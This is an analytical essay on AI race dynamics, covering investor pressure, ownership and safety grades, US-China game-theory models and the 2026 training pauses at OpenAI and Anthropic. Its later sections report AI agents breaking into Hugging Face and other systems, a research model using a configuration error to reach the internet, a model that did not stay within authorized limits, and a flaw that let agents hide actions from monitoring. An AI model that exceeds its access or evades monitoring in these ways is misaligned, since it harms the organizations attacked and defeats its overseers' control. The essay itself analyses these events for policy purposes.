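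According to press reports, investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

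| | Capped-profit company | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| **What investors can earn** | A limited multiple of their investment | No limit |
| **What the nonprofit receives** | Everything above the limits | About 26 per cent of the shares, and more if the price rises over tenfold in 15 years |
| **Who appoints the directors** | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also kept a safety committee that can stop a model's release. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. The Foundation gave up its claim to most of the money if OpenAI succeeds far more than expected. Under the old rules, an early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Without that limit, investors have more reason to favor gambling on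 an enormous success.

The investors' known conditions concerned their share of the profits, not faster releases. But OpenAI needed investors partly because of competition. In its December 2024 announcement, it cited the hundreds of billions of dollars that other companies were investing in AI as a sign of what it would have to spend. The final agreement also committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which received about 27 per cent of the shares. OpenAI needs a great deal of revenue to meet that commitment, regardless of who appoints its directors.

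### Would investors accept a truce?

Investor pressure could be part of the trap or a separate cause of racing. If investors mainly fear that a rival will take the market, they pass competitive pressure on to the company. If they need the company to grow whatever its rivals do, an agreement among developers to slow down would not satisfy them.

If every frontier developer stopped releasing new models for a year and customers kept paying as before, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion at the third-quarter rate, against $69.8 billion in commitments due within a year. It would also have to pay its staff, but it has more than $200 billion in reserve, including the proceeds of its share sales, so it could afford the truce. It could probably survive stopping alone for a year, even if it lost half its revenue. Anthropic therefore has the spare resources that Alexander thought could hold a trap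 back, at least for a while. But most of its commitments fall due later, and it would struggle to pay them if customers had left for good. The financial danger of slowing down therefore comes mainly from Anthropic's rivals.

OpenAI would find a truce harder. If its revenue and costs stayed at their third-quarter levels, it would lose about $44 billion in a year. It could save money by training fewer models, but only if its contracts let it use less computing power or resell what it didn't need. Its investors would also have to wait longer for the growth they had paid for. So even if Anthropic promised to honor a truce, OpenAI would still have a reason to keep going. Competition adds to this pressure. Jin reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers from Anthropic.

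Some investors have little reason to care which company wins. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), and its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Nvidia has also invested in both companies. A shareholder in two rivals gains nothing when one takes customers from the other, so it might welcome a truce. But Amazon rents out computers and Nvidia sells chips, and both earn more when AI developers spend more.

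### Developers with other owners

If outside investors cause the haste, developers that don't need their money should be slower and more careful. The Future of Life Institute's "AI Safety Index" (July 2025) is a rough measure of care. Expert reviewers graded companies on criteria such as how they assess dangers and what they tell the public.

| Developer | Main source of money at the time | Safety grade |
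|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors | C+ |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | C |
| Google DeepMind | Google's profits | C− |
| xAI | Outside investors and Musk | D |
| Meta | Its own profits | D |
| DeepSeek | A hedge fund with the same founder | F |

The two companies with the best grades depended on outside investors, while DeepSeek, which had the worst, did not. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company was short of advanced chips, and had never been short of money. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model for anyone to download, only about four months after OpenAI showed its first such model. The grades have a weakness, since they reward companies for publishing their policies, and a company that courts investors and Western customers has more reason to do that than a Chinese laboratory with a private backer.

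At Meta, the pressure to spend came from Mark Zuckerberg, whom shareholders can't remove because he controls most of the votes. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow to build superintelligence was the greater risk. The next month Meta raised its spending plans, and its shares fell by about 11 per cent in a day. Zuckerberg was spending more than many of his investors wanted, out of ambition, fear of rivals or both.

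Google's founders also control most of its votes, as they did before ChatGPT appeared. Google therefore faced new competition, but no change in control, when it hurried to release its own chatbot. This favors the trap explanation, although shareholders worried about Google's search business may have added to the pressure.

Investors will also fund a company that puts off making money. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. Its backers may only have been betting on a famous scientist, and they could lose patience.

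These comparisons rest on seven companies, with only one or two for most kinds of ownership. The companies also vary in their founders, countries, age and size, any of which might explain the differences. The ownership groups are also becoming harder to tell apart. Nairametrics reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion from outside investors, and Meta was seeking up to $95 billion by issuing shares. Following one company through such a change would be more informative than comparing different companies. If DeepSeek began to release models with less testing after it took outside money, while its rivals behaved as before, that would be evidence that its investors were responsible.

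### When investors want caution

Investors can also lose money when a developer is careless, as Google's did after Bard's mistake. Customers may avoid a developer whose models break into other companies' systems. Developers also risk lawsuits, such as one in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders would then bear losses that an insurer would otherwise have paid, which gives them a reason to want fewer accidents.

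An AI company can survive losing a large customer over restrictions on how its models are used. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters. However, the refusal only restricted one customer's use of the models and did not limit how fast Anthropic built new ones.

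Investors' doubts can slow a developer even when those doubts have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion in the autumn of 2026, then lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors began to question the high cost of data centers. A shortage of money might delay the next model, but it might equally lead a company to cut back on safety tests or release a model early to bring in revenue.

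Investors' interest in caution also has a limit, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion faces a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. A precaution that removed this danger would save the public $100 billion on average, but would save the company's shareholders only $15 billion, so they would reject it if it cost $20 billion. They have even less reason to pay to prevent human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its debt, Mowshowitz remarks that the two would "perform identically" if the company killed everyone.

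## The United States and China

Governments may have more to fear from losing the AI race than any company does, because a state that falls behind might lose the ability to defend itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before anyone else.

### Why racing might defeat itself

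*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind the usual case for a national program to build superintelligence, but argues that they support the opposite conclusion. The case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. To be decisive, the advantage would have to come suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. It would also have to leave the other side unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

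If China believed all this, it would regard an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centers and chip factories before the Americans could finish. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might try to keep the project secret, but the enormous data centers it needs would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it still expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

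A state that won the race would still have to control the AI it had built. An AI able to overpower any army could overpower its owner's army too, and the sudden progress that makes the advantage decisive leaves little time to learn how to control the AI. If control did work, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, and could use it to end the democracy that an American project was meant to protect.

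Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so they would need very little trust to cooperate.

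But the example assumes that winning alone is worth only 2. Katzke and Futerman's states want security rather than supremacy, so a state whose rival had stopped would have no reason to run even a small risk of disaster. A government that also wanted wealth or power would weigh that risk against the gains. Some Americans do want such gains, and Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

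### When a moratorium pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models states that value winning and examines when they would still choose a moratorium. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

In the model, if one state wins safely, it gets 1 and the other gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win.

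The chance of winning also depends on the leader's advantage in capability, Δ, and on uncertainty about the technology, σ. If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Racing against a state that pauses is like gaining 0.15 in capability. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both choose the same policy. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

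C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

If its rival races, it should pause anyway when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1

For a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), these formulas give the following outcomes:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, other races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
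| 0 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | – | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | – | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | – | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

Equal states are in a prisoner's dilemma if losing control of AI is as bad as a safe victory is good (C = 1), and in a trust dilemma if it is five times as bad (C = 5). A smaller prize (W) makes pausing easier. When W is 0.7, equal states can agree to pause once C reaches 0.8.

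The last row gives a reason to doubt that a large American lead would make the race safe. The leader is far enough ahead to pause, but the state behind may not follow, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

In this model, states that pause eventually proceed with full precautions, and one of them still wins. Two equal states that pause therefore each keep an even chance of winning, which they would lose under a permanent ban.

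### How likely is the winner to lose control?

Roussel and colleagues fix the chance of losing control of AI and vary how bad it would be. But governments may agree that losing control would be terrible and still disagree about how likely it is. A simpler example with similar features shows how much that disagreement matters.

Suppose a safe victory is worth 10, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a loss of control costs each state 20. A state that races alone always wins. If both race, each has an even chance, and if both hold back, each has an even chance of winning safely later. These are the average payoffs to state A:

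| Believed chance that a racing winner loses control | Both hold back | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | A should hold back if the chance that B will is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Never |
| 10% | 5 | 7 | −2 | 2.5 | Never |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 80% |
| 40% | 5 | −2 | −8 | −5 | 30% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma at 10 per cent and becomes a trust dilemma above about 17 per cent. The more dangerous both states think racing is, the less they need to trust each other.

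Convincing only one government of the danger would not help. If government A puts the risk at 10 per cent and government B puts it at 20 per cent, A will race whatever B does. B would hold back if it trusted its partner to do the same, but it can predict that A will race, so it does better to race too.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023 and President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results. But President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

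### What the two governments are trying to win

The US government says it is in a race. It called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We must stay ahead" and Trump as saying "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind.

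American actions have been less consistent. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. But in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. A government would be unlikely to allow such sales for a share of the revenue if it thought the chips would decide its survival. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those on foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

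Katzke and Futerman observed in 2024 that most American politicians wanted a general lead in technology, not a crash program to build superintelligence. Private companies still do most of the work of building AI and choose what to build.

China's 2017 national plan set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years. But the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about using AI. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet those targets without building anything close to superintelligence.

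Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has long said he wants to build AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence, backed by about $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used Wu's plan to argue that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. Wu's plan is good evidence of Alibaba's goals but weaker evidence of those of China's leaders.

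People who think China's government is pursuing AGI often cite a Communist Party leadership meeting of April 2023, which called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. Several Chinese cities have also funded research under that name. Skeptics reply that national plans put far more emphasis on using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Neither reading of the public documents rules out a secret program, although its data centers would be hard to hide.

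China's chip purchases are also hard to interpret. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. A government sprinting toward superintelligence would probably buy every good chip it could get, whereas one preparing for a long rivalry might accept slower progress now so that its own chipmakers have customers. The small number of orders therefore fits a long competition for economic strength and independence better than a sprint. But the chips, power stations and engineers that China acquires for that competition would also be useful if its leaders later decided to sprint.

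### Can talk of a race create one?

In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Such talk makes other countries look like enemies, leaves less room for careful discussion of safety, and can lead governments to race because they believe others already are.

Game theory supports the argument only for some games. Suppose two governments in a trust dilemma both put the risk of losing control at 20 per cent. Each should hold back if it is 85 per cent sure that the other will, but race if it is only 75 per cent sure. A few belligerent speeches could lower its confidence by that much. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would not affect the outcome, because both governments would race anyway.

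"The Most Dangerous Fiction" (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, and that American policy based on the belief that it is could help cause such a race. Chinese reactions to the chip restrictions give this some support. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators agree that more restrictions will only push the country's companies toward self-sufficiency. Some also think Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared losing the race, so talk of a race can make an offer to cooperate look like weakness.

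However, China was already trying to make its own chips in 2015, seven years before the main American restrictions, so it would have wanted to do so anyway. The restrictions may have made the effort more urgent.

The main reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the rivalry is real. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both countries' militaries also want AI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says China's army has sought to use it to make decisions faster than its enemies. In September 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

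Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh could accept all of this, since they acknowledged in their 2018 paper that countries and companies were competing in earnest. An army can want better drones, or a government more productive factories, without racing to build a machine that could defeat every rival. Trump's new name for AI makes the two kinds of competition harder to tell apart. A Chinese official who takes "whoever wins SI wins" literally could conclude that the United States is trying to build the decisive weapon in Katzke and Futerman's argument.

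### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). These were to be the first such talks under the Trump administration. Officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in September. A few days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

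*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are almost identical except for the name. Officials' later statements about the dialogue differ more.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Agreed purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
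| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **How officials present it** | A way to reduce shared risks while staying ahead | A step toward global rules, with a central role for the United Nations |

Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

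Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

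On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought minimal safeguards were a good thing, but when asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

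The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. China's foreign ministry said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had agreed with Biden in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would cover many more operations, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance.

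The details of the incident channel had also not been settled when the presidents met, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Public accounts do not make clear whether officials held the separate session of the dialogue planned for November.

Relations between the two armed forces have improved more visibly. Defense officials met in Washington and Shanghai in November to discuss how to communicate in a crisis and avoid dangerous encounters. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China but still insisted on a favorable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time later that month in Miami.

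None of these agreements requires either country to slow down. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". An incident channel would be useful to both states in either a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, because even committed rivals don't want to start a war over a runaway program, so having one doesn't show that they would accept a moratorium. But if both sides use it honestly, each will learn that the other tells the truth even when it is embarrassing, which they would need to know before relying on each other's promises to slow down.

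### Do the trap's predictions hold for states?

If the trap explanation is right, both governments would rather slow down together than race, but neither has said so. Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have "even greater opportunities for cooperation", according to Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026). His foreign minister, Wang Yi, says they have a joint responsibility to develop and govern AI well, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Neither Xi nor Wang proposed to stop or delay anything. Trump has rejected a slowdown outright, although he accepts "moderate regulations" for safety.

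A state caught in a multipolar trap should also be more willing to slow down when it is far ahead. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot", yet he opposes any regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That objection would apply even if China gave up AI. A desire for wealth therefore explains his remarks at least as well as fear of China does, though he may doubt that the lead will last.

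Chip restrictions are a partial test of what a state loses by slowing down. They have limited China's computing power since 2022, much as a pause would, though China did not choose them. Several years of restrictions have not ruined China, which is still close enough in AI to hope to catch up. The restrictions might have done more harm if superintelligence had arrived in the meantime.

Selection is also much weaker among states than among companies. Most countries have survived without ever trying to build frontier AI. Leaders who appear to fall behind may lose power, but voters and party colleagues can remove them for many other reasons.

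The prediction that a state will slow down if its rival credibly does so is untested, because neither the United States nor China has made an offer to slow down that the other could verify. The evidence shows that officials fear falling behind, but it doesn't show that this fear alone keeps them racing.

### China as a reason not to slow down

American companies now cast China as the rival that would build AI anyway, as Altman cast Google in his 2015 email to Musk. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would be effectively over if Chinese companies could train on any data they liked while American companies could not rely on fair use of copyrighted work. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. Nvidia wanted permission to sell China more chips. Companies can thus use the threat of a Chinese victory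 to argue for looser copyright rules or looser export rules, depending on their commercial interests.

Some people in China seem to use the same argument in reverse. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes a widely shared post, supposedly by a DeepSeek engineer, that compared Anthropic building superintelligence to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post's writer wanted open-source AI to win instead.

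Like the companies, Trump has argued that only China would gain from a slowdown. This is a serious objection to one American company slowing down alone, or to all of them slowing for longer than their lead over China, but it is a much weaker objection to a shorter pause by all of them. If Chinese developers were nine months behind, for example, American companies could spend six months on extra tests and still be ahead, provided the Chinese developers did not speed up and could not steal their work. Fear of China therefore can't explain why American companies race one another within that lead.

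How well a company protects its models is better evidence of whether it fears losing to China than what it tells Congress. A stolen model would give a Chinese competitor years of American research at once, so a company with that fear should be willing to pay for strong security even when that delays its next release.

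## The attempts to slow down in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of a model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

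OpenAI had already stopped some of its own training twice that year, and leaders and employees of competing developers were saying publicly that AI was advancing too fast. This makes 2026 the closest thing yet to a test of the trap explanation, because we can compare what they said with what they did.

### From a joint letter to separate pauses

In June, Anthropic favored a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone would mostly give the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI wrote the same week that no single company should decide how fast AI advances, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

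On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a one-sentence statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, shows that 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. The next day Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

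OpenAI had a more immediate problem, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems earlier that month. For two weeks in August, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Three days later Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organizations' systems during tests, said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

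Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both companies, then resigned from Anthropic before his stock options vested. On 8 September he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a superintelligence that can improve itself. His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than one in ten, Hindustan Times reports.

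Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in what AI models can do. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees.
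2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also supported Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis expressed support too. But Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety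 and security concerns without one.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

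On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for independent evaluation. It brought in Meta and xAI, but it covers checks on the companies' conduct and does not address the speed of their research.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic's delay became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law on frontier AI. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it got better at detecting misuse, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

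| What the developer held back | For how long | Reason it gave | Releases around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release** | Two weeks in August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be a critical cyber risk | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
| **OpenAI: training of its most capable models** | 11 days from 20 September | A research model had reached the internet | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
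| **Anthropic: pretraining of its next model** | At least six weeks from November | Better security and alignment | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November; Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November |

### What they say they want

According to the trap explanation, developers would rather all slow down than all race. The 2026 statements fit this, but some commit the speakers to very little. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the July signatories as asking for tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". Someone who thought the current pace was fine could have signed. OpenAI's own endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says only that the world may need to slow AI "at some point in the future".

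Amodei went further in September and said that companies must slow down now. He said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now that researchers have more capable models to study, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

But Amodei doesn't want AI development to stop. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits would be great, and companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone, and presumes he would not. If that is right, competition may explain why Anthropic goes faster than Amodei would like, but he would keep going without it because he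 believes in the benefits.

After Anthropic's statement in June, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

### Letting inspectors in

Opening up to inspection is better evidence of a company's sincerity than praising a slowdown, because an inspector may find something embarrassing. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can remove some kinds of information, and METR can object in public. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes these terms and cites a Reuters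 report from earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

Anthropic therefore gave up some control it had wanted to keep, but the concession was limited. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will struggle just to keep up with its internal documents. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not given evaluators everything "employee-like access" implied.

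METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had already carried out a pilot review at OpenAI. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. In mid-October, permanent evaluators at OpenAI had been promised but were not yet in place, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

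Both developers were presenting outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer without delaying it, so their support for it did not show that they wanted to slow down. Inspection would matter more to the race if developers later agreed on limits, because each could then check whether the others were complying.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone, within months of arguing that the pace of AI development should not depend on one company. This is evidence against a very tight trap, in which competition would punish every delay so severely that no developer would pause alone. The strength of that evidence depends on how much each pause set the company back and whether the company had much choice.

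OpenAI had little choice but to pause in August. Its agents had just attacked another company, and on 7 August it had concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had already promised in its Preparedness Framework to have safeguards during the development of such a model, so the pause kept an existing commitment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI describing the pause as a deliberate decision to slow down. OpenAI also said that the stricter security rules had caused significant costs and delays. But smaller training runs continued, and Astra was on its way to customers about two weeks after the announcement.

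A security failure also caused the September pause. OpenAI could hardly have kept training models that were getting past its defenses while customers, senators and the press were watching. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape and repaired the flaws they found. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The two training pauses totaled 25 days, and neither covered all of OpenAI's work.

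Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost more, since OpenAI lost a product it had planned to sell. However, businesses would not want an AI agent that ignores instructions working on their computers, and they would have noticed this fault. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if every rival had been reckless.

Anthropic's delay is harder to reconcile with a tight trap. Amodei says no incident caused the six-week delay, which he calls "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment and security, and Constantin reports that it is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior researchers.

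The delay still set progress back by less than six weeks. Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the lost progress, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Stronger security also protects Anthropic's commercial lead.

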